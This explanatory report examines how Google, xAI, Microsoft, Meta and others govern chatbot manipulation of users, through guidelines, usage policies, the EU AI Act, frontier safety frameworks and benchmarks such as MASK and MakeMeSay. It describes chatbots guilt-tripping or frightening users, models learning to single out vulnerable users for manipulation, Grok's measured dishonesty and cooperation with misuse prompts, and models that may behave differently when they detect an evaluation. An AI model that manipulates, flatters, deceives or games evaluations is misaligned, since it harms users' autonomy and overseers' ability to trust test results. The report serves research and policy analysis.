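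Google's guidelines cover a reply in which Gemini falsely tells a man that the blood-pressure tablets his doctor has prescribed destroy the kidneys within a year. The claim contradicts the medical consensus and could do him serious harm if he asked whether to take them. The guidelines would also cover a version of the farewell in which the chatbot told the user that going to sleep with a headache causes strokes and that they had better stay up and talk.

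In both cases the guidelines cover the false statement but not the use of fear. Gemini could instead frighten the man with statements that all agree with the medical literature. It could describe a rare side effect in horrible detail, return to it whenever he seemed reassured, and never mention the harm untreated high blood pressure does. A reviewer could perhaps argue that such a lopsided account is inaccurate, but Google's examples are of incorrect or unscientific information, not selective emphasis. This second conversation is also manipulative by the test El-Sayed and colleagues proposed, because it exploits his fear and leaves him less able to decide.

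Google DeepMind's own definition is narrower than theirs in one way, because it requires the choice itself to be harmful. It describes harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. That covers the man who gives up his tablets but probably not the adult who stays up for another twenty minutes, so adding this definition to the Gemini guidelines word for word might not change how they treat the farewell case.

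### A set of examples

Google doesn't present the six categories as a complete list of its concerns. It introduces them with "such as", and its broader aim of avoiding real-world harm could cover other outputs. According to the model card, Google DeepMind's testers also examine "desiderata", meaning desired qualities of the model's behavior, alongside the safety policies, but the card doesn't list these qualities. The testers also looked for problems outside the strict policies, possibly including manipulation, and found none they considered egregious.

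However, Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* describes the guidelines as a "narrow set" designed to limit outputs, and says that Google wants Gemini to decline fewer requests over time. This makes it less likely that the listed items are only examples from a much longer list.

A few lines in the approach statement bear indirectly on manipulation. Gemini should not convey a particular opinion or set of beliefs unless the user tells it to, and if someone asks for its opinion without giving their own, it should offer a range of views. This would restrain a chatbot from talking a man into moving to another city. It does little to stop a chatbot from answering a farewell with "please stay", because that isn't an opinion. The statement makes following the user's directions the top priority, and saying goodnight could arguably count as a direction. But Google also wants Gemini to be "genuine,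 curious, warm, and vibrant", and in one example it allows a follow-up question to show curiosity. A model trained on both ideas might reply with a goodnight or with a warm question about tomorrow.

The overview comes closer. Under the heading "Persona", Google acknowledges that Gemini may seem to have opinions or emotions "like love or sadness", because it learned from language in which people express theirs. Google calls this impression incorrect and treats it as a limitation of the technology. It says that it has developed guidelines on how Gemini represents itself and continues to train the model to give objective responses. So Google seems to regard "I will be sad" as a mistake with adults as well as children. But the overview doesn't quote the persona guidelines, so readers can't tell whether they go as far as Sparrow's or whether they cover asking someone to stay. In the terms used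 earlier, the public list is silent on manipulation, but Google apparently also has an indirect rule that it hasn't published.

Other Google documents address related issues. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) restricts what users may do with the company's AI, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a form of misuse to test for. The help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice, which leaves them responsible for avoiding overreliance.

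Google doesn't appear to have published anything as full as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Microsoft joined those two companies on 14 September 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette, when it published a "humanist AI code of conduct". In a report on its procedures published in February, Google (2026) describes reviews before each launch, and monitoring afterwards that draws on user feedback and logs of how people use its products. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini : Google's reassuring operational approach*, contrasts this procedural approach with Anthropic's. Monitoring logs could in principle reveal patterns that checks on single replies miss, such as a chatbot raising a new subject at every goodbye, but only if someone decided that this was a fault and looked for it.

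### Stronger protections for teenagers

Google's clearest public statements about attachment apply only to minors. Google published *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) on 7 April 2026, amid a growing number of lawsuits accusing AI chatbots of cultivating emotional dependency (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*). The update lists protections that already existed for younger users. Some are designed to prevent Gemini from acting like a companion, including guardrails against claiming to be human or to have human attributes. Others aim to prevent emotional dependence by keeping Gemini from using language that simulates intimacy or expresses needs.

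If the person saying goodnight were fifteen, these protections would probably cover the whole reply, because sadness is a human attribute and "please stay" expresses a need. This improves on Sparrow's rules, which covered the sadness but arguably not the request. A chatbot could still get around the Gemini protections by offering another story without saying that it wanted anything.

Jones Bell and Richardson, both Google executives, describe what the protections are for but don't report how well they work. An outside assessment, Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections*, is unfavorable overall. It finds that the version Google automatically gives users aged 13 to 17 appears to be essentially the adult Gemini with extra filters, and that this version answers older and younger teenagers in the same way. Persona protections would be a real difference from the adult version if they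 worked as Google intends.

Google describes fewer protections for adults. The same announcement says that Google has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to distinguish gently between subjective experience and objective fact. This rule about process is useful against sycophancy. Google also trains Gemini to recognize when someone may be in an acute mental health crisis and to direct them to human help. Neither measure covers the adult in the farewell case, who is lonely and wants to go to bed, but has no false belief to correct and isn't in crisis.

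Jones Bell and Richardson don't explain why the limits on intimacy and expressed needs apply only to minors. A likely reason is that adults may want Gemini to play an affectionate character, and Google's general approach is to let them ("Gemini is what you make it", in the words of its approach statement). That would justify lifting the limits only for adults who ask for such a character, and in the farewell case nobody asked for one.

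Google may be considering a protection that would reach more people. Android Authority's *Love Gemini?* (2026) describes code in a test version of the Google app for a pop-up that would suggest a break after long use and remind people that they are talking to an AI. Google hadn't announced the feature, and Android Authority warns that features found this way may never be released. It might also be optional, like the similar reminder on YouTube. The reminder would respond to the length of a conversation, which the six categories don't cover, but it wouldn't change what Gemini writes when the user tries to leave.

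## Bans on users manipulating other people

Google's guidelines for Gemini don't cover manipulation, but the company's separate rules for users of its AI forbid some ways of manipulating other people. Most developers have a document like this, called an acceptable-use policy or usage policy. It is part of the contract between developer and customer, and it lists what customers may not do with the model, such as writing malware or planning violence. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers, all of which disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited.

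These policies mostly don't limit how a chatbot treats its own user, but they can indirectly when a business writes the chatbot's instructions.

### What the policies forbid

Some policies apply to almost anyone who uses the service. Google's, last changed in December 2024, covers anyone using a Google product that refers to it. The policy for xAI's chatbot Grok, now published under the company name SpaceXSI (2026), covers consumers, developers and businesses. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) covers individuals and businesses, but only on Mistral's own platform. It exempts the company's open-source models and any copies that customers run on their own machines.

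Others add duties for businesses. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, forbids customers to let anyone else misuse its AI. So does Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, a model that people can download and run themselves. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, requires those that build apps on its models to hold their own users to similar rules. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, in its version of April 2025, addresses customers, users and even the applications that customers build. (It is a different document from the humanist code that Microsoft published in September 2026.)

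| Policy | Whom it binds | Wording closest to a ban on manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Users of products that refer to it | "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | Anyone who uses the model or lets others use it | "Intentionally deceive or mislead others" |
| SpaceXSI | Consumers, developers and businesses | "defrauding", "scamming", and "Misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI" |
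| Microsoft | Business customers, their users and their applications | Subliminal techniques "with the intent to manipulate or distort the behavior of a person" |
| AWS | Customers, including for what they let others do | "intentional disinformation or deception" |
| Mistral AI | Individuals and businesses on its platform | Content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others" |
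| Cohere | All users, with extra duties for businesses that build apps | "subliminal or purposefully deceptive techniques" |

Most of these clauses are about lying, but much manipulation doesn't involve a lie. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a letter that will make his grown daughter feel too guilty to move abroad. If every sentence in the letter is true, it probably breaks none of the clauses in the table. Google and SpaceXSI use "manipulating" to mean tampering with the model or the service, and Cohere uses it in a clause about public opinion. OpenAI's usage policy is broader and would probably cover the letter, because it forbids using the company's services to "manipulate or deceive" people.

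Meta's rules vary by product. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clause on deception as the Llama 3 policy. But Muse Glimmer, a downloadable model from August 2026, has an Apache 2.0 license, according to the model card that arpecious reposted in *Optime 30B*. This standard open-source license doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Businesses that use Meta's models over the internet accept separate terms, which make them responsible for their own users' compliance. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, recorded these terms in August 2026.

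Meta also has terms for its assistant, Meta AI, which it changed in 2026. *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, from The Ledger, a newsletter about terms of service, reports that Meta shortened the list of prohibited activities from 14 to 8. The six it removed were about social scoring, predictive policing, scraping images of faces, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric data and identifying them in public in real time. Meta may only have moved them, since The Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes* reports that the company added six bans from the EU's AI Act to its global acceptable-use policy. All six come from Article 5 of the act, which originally banned eight practices, and the other two concern manipulation. Meta may address manipulation in the eight prohibitions it kept, which The Ledger doesn't quote.

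### Article 5 and the missing word

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behavior and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

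Microsoft says it designed its code to align better with new regulations, such as the AI Act. The code's clause on vulnerabilities follows the act almost word for word. Like the act, it applies where distorting someone's behavior is "the objective, or the effect", so it can cover unintended harm. The clause on techniques differs more from the act. It forbids deception and subliminal techniques, such as signals that people can't consciously perceive, but not techniques that are manipulative in other ways.

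An earlier version, Microsoft's 2024 *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, prohibited "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This was stricter than Article 5 in one respect, because it didn't require harm. Microsoft merged this code with two others in 2025 and says it removed redundancies, but the merged code's bans on deception and subliminal signals don't cover everything the older wording did.

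Cohere's clause on techniques also resembles Article 5, including the condition about significant harm, but leaves out "manipulative". Microsoft's rules and, as far as The Ledger's reports show, Meta's are also close to Article 5 but omit its ban on manipulative techniques. None of the three companies gives a reason. One possible reason is that many of their customers work in advertising and sales, where persuasion is hard to distinguish from manipulation and a company might not want to promise to police it.

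### Who does wrong, and to whom

These are all use bans, which forbid customers from using the model for certain purposes. Rules about the model's own behavior are conduct rules.

Under a use ban, the user is the wrongdoer and the chatbot is his tool. For example, a con man might have a chatbot write love letters to a widow he met online. She is the victim, although she may never have used a chatbot or agreed to anyone's terms. Cohere's separate policy for C4AI, its research lab, bans "catfishing", which roughly describes what he is doing. Google says it uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse, such as attempts to generate content for dangerous or illegal activities. A developer that notices misuse usually suspends or closes the account, and Mistral AI may also report the matter to the authorities.

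If the widow talks to a chatbot herself and it tells her that it cares about her more than her children do, a conduct rule would apply to that reply whether or not anyone had asked for it. Because the widow is both the user and the victim, there is no offender's account to close, so the developer has to treat the reply as a fault and change the model's training or its system prompt. Conduct rules have their own weakness here, because usually only the developer that wrote the rule can enforce it.

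No clause in the table applies to the farewell reply. If a developer enforced its policy anyway, it would close the account of the person its chatbot had manipulated.

Companies check both users' requests and their models' replies. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automatic classifiers look for harmful content, such as incitement to violence, in both on Bedrock, the AWS service that gives businesses access to AI models. SpaceXSI lets users report a bad reply from within Grok, and Cohere asks people to report violations "including by any Outputs". These checks could bring a manipulative reply to a company's attention. But the penalties in the policies apply to customers, and a classifier for violent content would not be designed to flag a chatbot's sad goodbye.

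AWS also makes customers and their users responsible for all decisions they make based on its AI. Under this policy, if an app running on AWS guilts someone into staying up until two in the morning, the user and the app's maker are responsible for that decision.

### A business that tells its chatbot to manipulate

A ban on manipulative uses can affect a chatbot's behavior when the developer's customer is a business. For example, a gym might use a chatbot on its website to handle cancellations and instruct it, in the system prompt, to make people feel guilty about leaving. When a woman asks to cancel, the chatbot replies that her trainer will be heartbroken. The gym has accepted the developer's policy, so if the policy forbids this, the developer can cut off the gym's access.

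If her trainer has never heard of her, the reply is a lie, and most of the policies in the table probably forbid it. But the gym could easily avoid lying. The chatbot might truthfully say, "You told us in January that you were doing this for your children," which could work better than the line about the trainer. The rules against deception from Google, AWS, Mistral AI and Meta (for Llama) wouldn't cover that message.

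Cohere's policy forbids "deceptive or abusive practices" that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, disability or socio-economic status, and lists "high-pressure sales tactics" as an example. The clause doesn't require significant harm. It would cover a gym that pressured confused pensioners to keep paying, and might cover one that pressured everyone. SpaceXSI lets people use its service so long as they use it "to be a good human". A gym that did either would arguably break that condition, but the phrase is so broad that it gives businesses little idea of what they may do.

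Microsoft's 2024 code would probably have covered the line about the children if that line left the woman less able to make an informed decision. Under the 2025 code, the developer would need to show that the gym had exploited one of the listed vulnerabilities and that significant harm was likely, or rely on the code's general ban on harming people.

A gym's chatbot might also guilt customers without being told to. Most of the policies wouldn't apply, because they depend on someone's purpose. AWS forbids "intentional" deception, Meta's rule for Llama begins with "Intentionally", and Mistral AI's clause covers "deliberately" misleading content. Microsoft's clause on vulnerabilities, however, can apply without intent, and its customers must test their applications continuously and fix undesirable behavior. Customers who build systems that act with little or no human involvement must ensure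 that those systems comply with Microsoft's code. In effect, Microsoft makes the business responsible for what the model does, which is about as close as a ban on certain uses gets to a rule about the model's own behavior.

Even so, a companion app built on Microsoft's services could probably give the farewell reply. Loneliness isn't clearly one of the listed vulnerabilities, and a short delay in going to bed isn't significant harm. A romance app is another matter, since Microsoft bans customers from creating erotic or romantic chatbots at all. (Companion companies have policies of their own.)

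How much these bans restrain businesses depends on how developers enforce them, and outsiders know little about that. In 2024, Stanford CRFM reported that only three of the ten developers it examined disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Customers of a business such as a gym can't see its chatbot's system prompt, so they may not know that there is anything to report.

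### Developers that run their own chatbots

When a developer runs its own chatbot, as Google does with Gemini and Meta does with Meta AI, it is also the deployer, meaning the company that puts the model into a product. There is no business customer in between, so the use ban binds only the person chatting. If a developer told its own chatbot to make people feel guilty about leaving, as the gym did, it would not break its acceptable-use policy, because the policy consists of promises that customers make to the developer.

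Limits on the developer have to come from something other than bans on users. Microsoft says it assumes operational responsibility for its own Copilot, and its transparency note for the consumer version describes how the system prompt helps control behavior. Microsoft's example of a line the prompt might include is an instruction not to create content that could cause "physical, emotional, or financial harm". This would be a conduct rule, since it governs the model's behavior whatever the user intends. But it is about outcomes, so the farewell reply would break it only if asking someone to stay counted as emotional harm. In its guidelines for developing Amazon's Nova models, AWS lists kinds of content to moderate, much as Google does for Gemini.

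Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to developers that supply AI systems in the EU as well as to companies that use them, and a developer can't escape it by making customers responsible in its terms. Its condition of significant harm still excludes most everyday manipulation.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

A defender of use bans could argue that they address most of the problem, because most harm from manipulation begins with people who have a reason to manipulate others, such as con men and propagandists. A chatbot lets one such person write to thousands of strangers, but the developer can look for signs of manipulation in that person's requests. Under a ban based on purpose, the model can still write a manipulative villain for a novelist, which a clumsy rule about outputs might prevent. Mistral AI's stated principles fit this view. The company says technology should be "as neutral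 as possible" and wants to minimize abuse while trusting users to choose their own controls.

This is a good case for use bans, but it doesn't show that they are enough. A model trained on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, can learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to, because flattery or pressure may earn more approval from some users than honest help does. Work on Sparrow had already shown that rewarding only preferred replies can lead to more rule-breaking.

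Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive without being instructed to. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the rest properly. More safety training, or having another model filter out bad replies, helped in some experiments but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

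Since the users were simulated and the researchers had made some of them vulnerable, the results show that this can happen but not how often it happens in real products. They also don't refute the claim that most harm begins with someone's intent, but they do show a kind of manipulation that a use ban is poorly suited to catching. If a gym rewards its chatbot for every membership it saves, the chatbot could learn to make members feel guilty about cancelling, even if the gym never asks it to. A developer could cause a similar problem by training its own chatbot to keep people talking. A monitoring system would find no suspicious request in either case, so the developer would have to test how the model treats users, including the few who are easiest to manipulate.

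## Manipulation as a capability to be measured

Google DeepMind and xAI both test their models for manipulation under their frontier safety frameworks. The frameworks treat manipulation much as they treat knowledge of virology, as an ability that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. The tests are mainly meant to detect that ability, rather than smaller harms such as making someone feel too guilty to cancel a gym membership. A model with little of the ability passes, even if it tries to manipulate a lonely user.

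### Google's threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the addition as a category for models that could become persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of four risk domains, with weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research.

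The framework centers on "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, Google DeepMind works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the minimum abilities it would need. The version of April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), puts several conditions on the level for manipulation:

- The model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
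- It can do this over the course of its interactions with people, in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified.
- The likely result is additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The farewell reply falls far short of this level. Even the case of the man whom a chatbot frightens into stopping his blood-pressure tablets would not be enough on its own, because Google DeepMind would need evidence that the model could manipulate people in this way reliably and on a large scale.

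Google also classes harmful manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model's capabilities to cause harm. The wrongdoer is therefore a person acting deliberately, as in an acceptable-use policy. Another part of the framework covers misalignment, roughly meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. But that part is about models that could evade oversight or undermine human control, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that pleads with someone to stay.

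Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to see whether a model is getting close to a critical level. It sets an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the level. If a model crosses the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the level, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response. The response usually consists of safeguards such as more safety training, monitoring and action against accounts. If the company judges that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the threshold instead. Under its policy, Google can release a model that has reached the level only after an internal governance body has reviewed a safety case and accepted the remaining risk.

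This procedure protects against manipulation less than it appears to. Google DeepMind calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage. In the April version, it also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, so no level covers a model whose manipulation could cause significant but not severe harm.

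When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, releasing Google's model adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but two rivals could each cite the other's model to justify releasing their own. In an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk rates the April version as an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

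### Experiments with people

To apply a threshold like this, a developer needs some way of finding out how much a model can change people's minds. In March 2026, Google DeepMind described a method that uses human participants:

1. Researchers record each participant's attitude before the experiment.
2. They assign participants at random to one of three conditions: a baseline without AI, a model with explicit steering, or a model without explicit steering.
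3. They measure attitudes again, test for effects on behavior, survey the participants and debrief them.

Google DeepMind measures efficacy (whether the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it). Comparing the AI conditions with the baseline shows what the model adds. Comparing the AI condition that has explicit steering with the one that doesn't helps to show how much the manipulation depends on someone steering the model. If a model manipulated people nearly as often without explicit steering, catching ill-intentioned customers would not solve the problem.

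Measuring behavior is useful because people may report a new opinion in a survey without acting on it. But good arguments change minds too, so researchers also have to look at how the model caused the change.

An average across participants can hide harm to a few of them. In simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, for example, models learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. Researchers would also struggle to reproduce the months of daily conversation in which a companion chatbot wins someone's trust, and ethical limits would restrict their attempts.

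### xAI's limit on lying

xAI began with rules about how its models tend to behave, as well as what they are able to do. xAI (2025), in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, sorted the behaviors it tests into abuse potential (such as how easily users can trick the model), "concerning propensities" and "dual-use capabilities" (such as hacking skills). It counted deception and sycophancy as concerning propensities. Both are close relatives of manipulation, but xAI discussed them under the risk of humans losing control of AI, with no mention of harm to the person in the conversation.

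The framework included a numerical limit on lying. It used MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model states what it believes when it is under pressure to lie. Researchers give the model an incentive to lie and record its answer. They then ask separately, without that pressure, to find out what it believes, and compare the two. For example, a model might have to answer customers on behalf of a company that sells a dangerous heater. If it tells a customer that the heater is safe, but consistently says that it isn't when asked without that pressure, the first answer counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

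xAI's condition for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. For comparison, it required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. MASK puts models under pressure, so a rate of nearly one half doesn't mean that a model lies in nearly half of ordinary conversations. It is still a lenient limit, and one model came very close to it. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November 2025, the version that reasons before answering had a rate of 0.49, and the version that answers directly had 0.46.

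In the August framework, xAI also stated that it used the system prompt to instruct its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead the user. This conduct rule addresses manipulation indirectly and would cover an invented salary but not a truthful guilt trip. xAI (2025) kept both the limit and the description of this instruction when it revised the framework in December.

### Four risks and three plans

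In the new version, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) names harmful manipulation as one of four main risk domains, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It credits the terms and the choice of domains to the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU developed under the AI Act. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a model framework with the same four categories. That framework covers risks that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This is a higher bar than in Article 5 of the AI Act, where significant harm to a single person can be enough.

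xAI describes harmful manipulation as the risk of models with "high manipulative capabilities" being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. This definition matches the one in Google DeepMind's April framework word for word, although xAI's footnote cites only the Code. Either way, the definition again concerns misuse.

The framework then explains how xAI will address each domain except manipulation. In the subsection on weapons, xAI promises heightened safeguards when a user shows an intent to develop them. The one on cyberattacks describes benchmarks, refusal training, filters and monitoring. The one on loss of control mentions training against deception and sycophancy. The framework has no subsection on manipulation and does not specify which tests xAI would use or what it would do about a bad result.

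xAI now names the risk of manipulation, and its general procedure applies to every risk it identifies. The company commits to analyzing each risk, evaluating the model and releasing it only if the risk is acceptable. Its methods may include studying effects on vulnerable groups. But xAI now makes fewer public commitments that an outsider could check. It has dropped the limit of 1 in 2 on MASK without setting another number, and it no longer states that system prompts tell models not to deceive users, though it may still give that instruction.

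### The codeword game

xAI had already tested for harmful manipulation before the new framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, says that models with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could help create large disinformation campaigns or damage society's ability to know what is true. To measure this skill, xAI used MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised.

In the game, one model (the attacker) tries to get another (the defender) to say a codeword, without saying it first. The attacker loses if the defender guesses what the codeword is or hasn't said it after 15 turns. Suppose the codeword is "umbrella". The attacker might ask for help packing for a week in Scotland and complain that its raincoat leaks. If the defender suggests an umbrella, the attacker wins. If the attacker mentions the rain too often, the defender may guess the codeword.

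Grok 4 won 13% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini that doesn't reason before answering, and Grok 4.20 won 8%. The table compares these results with other rates from xAI's cards. Lower rates are better for safety. Grok 4.1's figures in the first three rows are for the version that reasons before answering. All of Grok 4.20's figures are for a single model, not the mode in which several copies work together.

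| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMeSay, games won | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| MASK, dishonesty | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy, changed answers | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Sycophancy, contrasting beliefs | 0.36 | not reported | 0.35 |
| Validating a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Cooperation with misuse, chat | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Cooperation with misuse, agentic tasks | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
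| Cooperation with misuse, system-prompt override | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

xAI argues that MakeMeSay is a particularly simple test of manipulation, and that a model that does badly on it is unlikely to pose significant risks through advanced persuasion. This is a fair inference if harder kinds of manipulation need the same skills. But the threat xAI describes is a model that changes what people believe, and a defender can say "umbrella" without changing its mind about anything. The defender is also a small language model, which can't be lonely or frightened. The game mostly tests whether a model can steer a conversation towards a hidden goal, and a propagandist who wants a thousand misleading posts doesn't need that.

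The cards also don't give the number of games or a margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether the differences between 0.13, 0.00 and 0.08 are meaningful. It would be surprising if Grok 4.1 had lost all ability to persuade, since xAI advertised it as more natural and fluid in conversation.

In that model's card, xAI calls persuasiveness "dual-use" because it makes models more engaging and also better at manipulating users' behavior. Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep a model engaging, whereas they have no such reason to keep its knowledge of nerve agents and may have one to remove it.

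### Honesty, flattery and obedience

The MASK and sycophancy figures more closely reflect how a model treats its user. Dishonesty fell from 0.43 in Grok 4 to 0.27 in Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK. xAI calls Grok 4.20 significantly more honest and suggests that better instruction-following may be the reason.

Grok 4.20 did better than Grok 4 on one of the two sycophancy tests but about the same on the other. In the first, which Anthropic devised, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate and says it might be nitrogen. Grok 4.20 changed its answer in 4% of cases, compared with 7% for Grok 4 and 19% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. (xAI lists this test under "Manipulation" in its card for Grok 4.1.) In the second, xAI takes a question from a real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings, and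 writes one version in which the user believes in aliens and another in which the user doesn't. It then checks whether the model's replies differ substantially. They did in 35% of pairs for Grok 4.20, almost the same as for Grok 4.

A model can therefore reject a plain factual error and still adjust its opinions to suit the person asking. The UFO test is probably a better guide to everyday flattery, because people more often ask chatbots whether they are right about something than ask about sodium bicarbonate. Not every difference between paired replies is flattery, though, since a good answer to a believer might address different points.

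The last row in the table is the most worrying. xAI ran an automated audit in which an AI tool built detailed scenarios to pressure Grok into bad behavior. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated at a rate of 0.32, twice that of Grok 4. xAI calls this a side effect of better compliance with system prompts, which may also have made Grok more honest on MASK. xAI didn't publish how many of the scenarios involved manipulating a user, so the figure is only indirect evidence of how Grok would respond to a business that told it to make people feel guilty. It does suggest that Grok's behavior depends a good deal on its instructions.

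### What changed in the summer of 2026

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) appeared on 14 July, two weeks after the framework that made harmful manipulation a main risk domain. It has no section on manipulation and no MakeMeSay result. The contents of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, don't include such a section either. xAI may have run tests without publishing them. Both models also launched mainly as tools for coding and office work, with release in the consumer apps to follow later, which could explain why manipulation seemed less pressing.

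The Grok 4.5 card reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and a sycophancy rate of 0.01%, and the Grok 4.6 card reports 1.90% and 0.04%. xAI had changed both tests since Grok 4.20, so the much lower rates don't necessarily show an improvement. The new sycophancy benchmark is internal and measures whether the model abandons correct answers. The closest test to the one with contrasting beliefs is the Grok 4.5 card's test of "epistemic bias", which compares the model's responses to opposing framings of the same question and gives a bias rate of 20.4%. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't list that test. The new honesty test, MASK-Rectified, doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. xAI also describes the Grok 4.5 honesty result as a "release indicator", not a pass-or-fail test.

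The change to MASK is reasonable for measuring honesty, since an actor playing Iago isn't lying to the audience, but it makes the test less useful for companion chatbots. If a chatbot playing a character tells a user "I waited up for you," the statement might not count as a lie, but it could still make the user feel guilty.

### Can it, does it, may it

A model's ability to manipulate people is separate from its tendency to do so and from whether its developer allows it. Companies often treat an answer about one as an answer about the others. MakeMeSay and Google's critical level concern ability. MASK and the sycophancy tests measure tendencies, but towards lying and flattery rather than manipulation in general. Whether a model is allowed to manipulate people depends on its developer's rules, which test scores don't measure.

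Suppose a company builds a companion app on a model that has never won a game of MakeMeSay. The app's system prompt tells the model to play a jealous girlfriend who is hurt whenever the user mentions his friends. The user writes that he is having dinner with Daniel, a colleague, and the chatbot replies, "You never told me about any Daniel. I thought tonight was ours."

The company had supplied the tactic, so the model only had to write in character, which language models do well. It didn't need the skills that the game tests, such as keeping a secret or carrying out a plan over 15 turns. The reply might work because the man is fond of the character and doesn't want to upset her. xAI has written personas for Grok, so this kind of instruction is plausible.

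Training a model to describe itself honestly may not help here. xAI reports that Grok 4.20 consistently denied having first-person experiences when testers asked about consciousness, which is close to what DeepMind wanted from Sparrow. But a model can deny having experiences in a test and still say it feels hurt when a system prompt tells it to play a jealous character.

Conversely, a model could be extremely good at changing people's minds but almost never do so improperly, because its developer trained it not to. Google's framework would still require safeguards if such a model reached the critical level, and it should, because someone could steal the model and remove that training, or find a way around it.

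Tendencies can also vary between models of similar ability. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports tests of how often models try to persuade, whether or not they succeed. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus almost always tried on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and tried less often on plainly harmful ones. In a later round, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse. An attempt at persuasion isn't necessarily manipulative, but the results show why a developer can't infer its model's behavior from its abilities.

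### What capability tests are good for

Capability tests have advantages over written rules. It is easier to agree on whether the defender said "umbrella" than on whether a guilt trip is manipulation. A company can run the same test on every new model before release, when it has not yet harmed anyone, and see whether the score is rising. Google DeepMind and xAI also commit to withholding a model if the risk is unacceptable, which is a stronger response than closing an account after misuse.

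Testing a model's ability to persuade is especially useful for assessing misuse. A developer can't foresee every instruction a propagandist might write, but if the model is bad at persuasion, those instructions won't help much. This is why xAI ran its capability tests without safeguards. The results should show what someone could do with the model after getting past its training to refuse.

The argument is weaker for a chatbot's everyday behavior, because everyday manipulation takes little skill. Most people can make a friend feel guilty about leaving a party, but very few could run a successful disinformation campaign. If a framework sets its threshold at the ability to run such a campaign, every model that is only as manipulative as an ordinary person will fall below it. Such a model may talk to millions of people a day, in conversations that are each too trivial to count as high-stakes.

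Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. They might perform below their ability in a capability test, or behave better than usual in a test of their tendencies. xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9% of the company's audits that it might be in an evaluation, and acknowledged that the model could have noticed in others without mentioning it.

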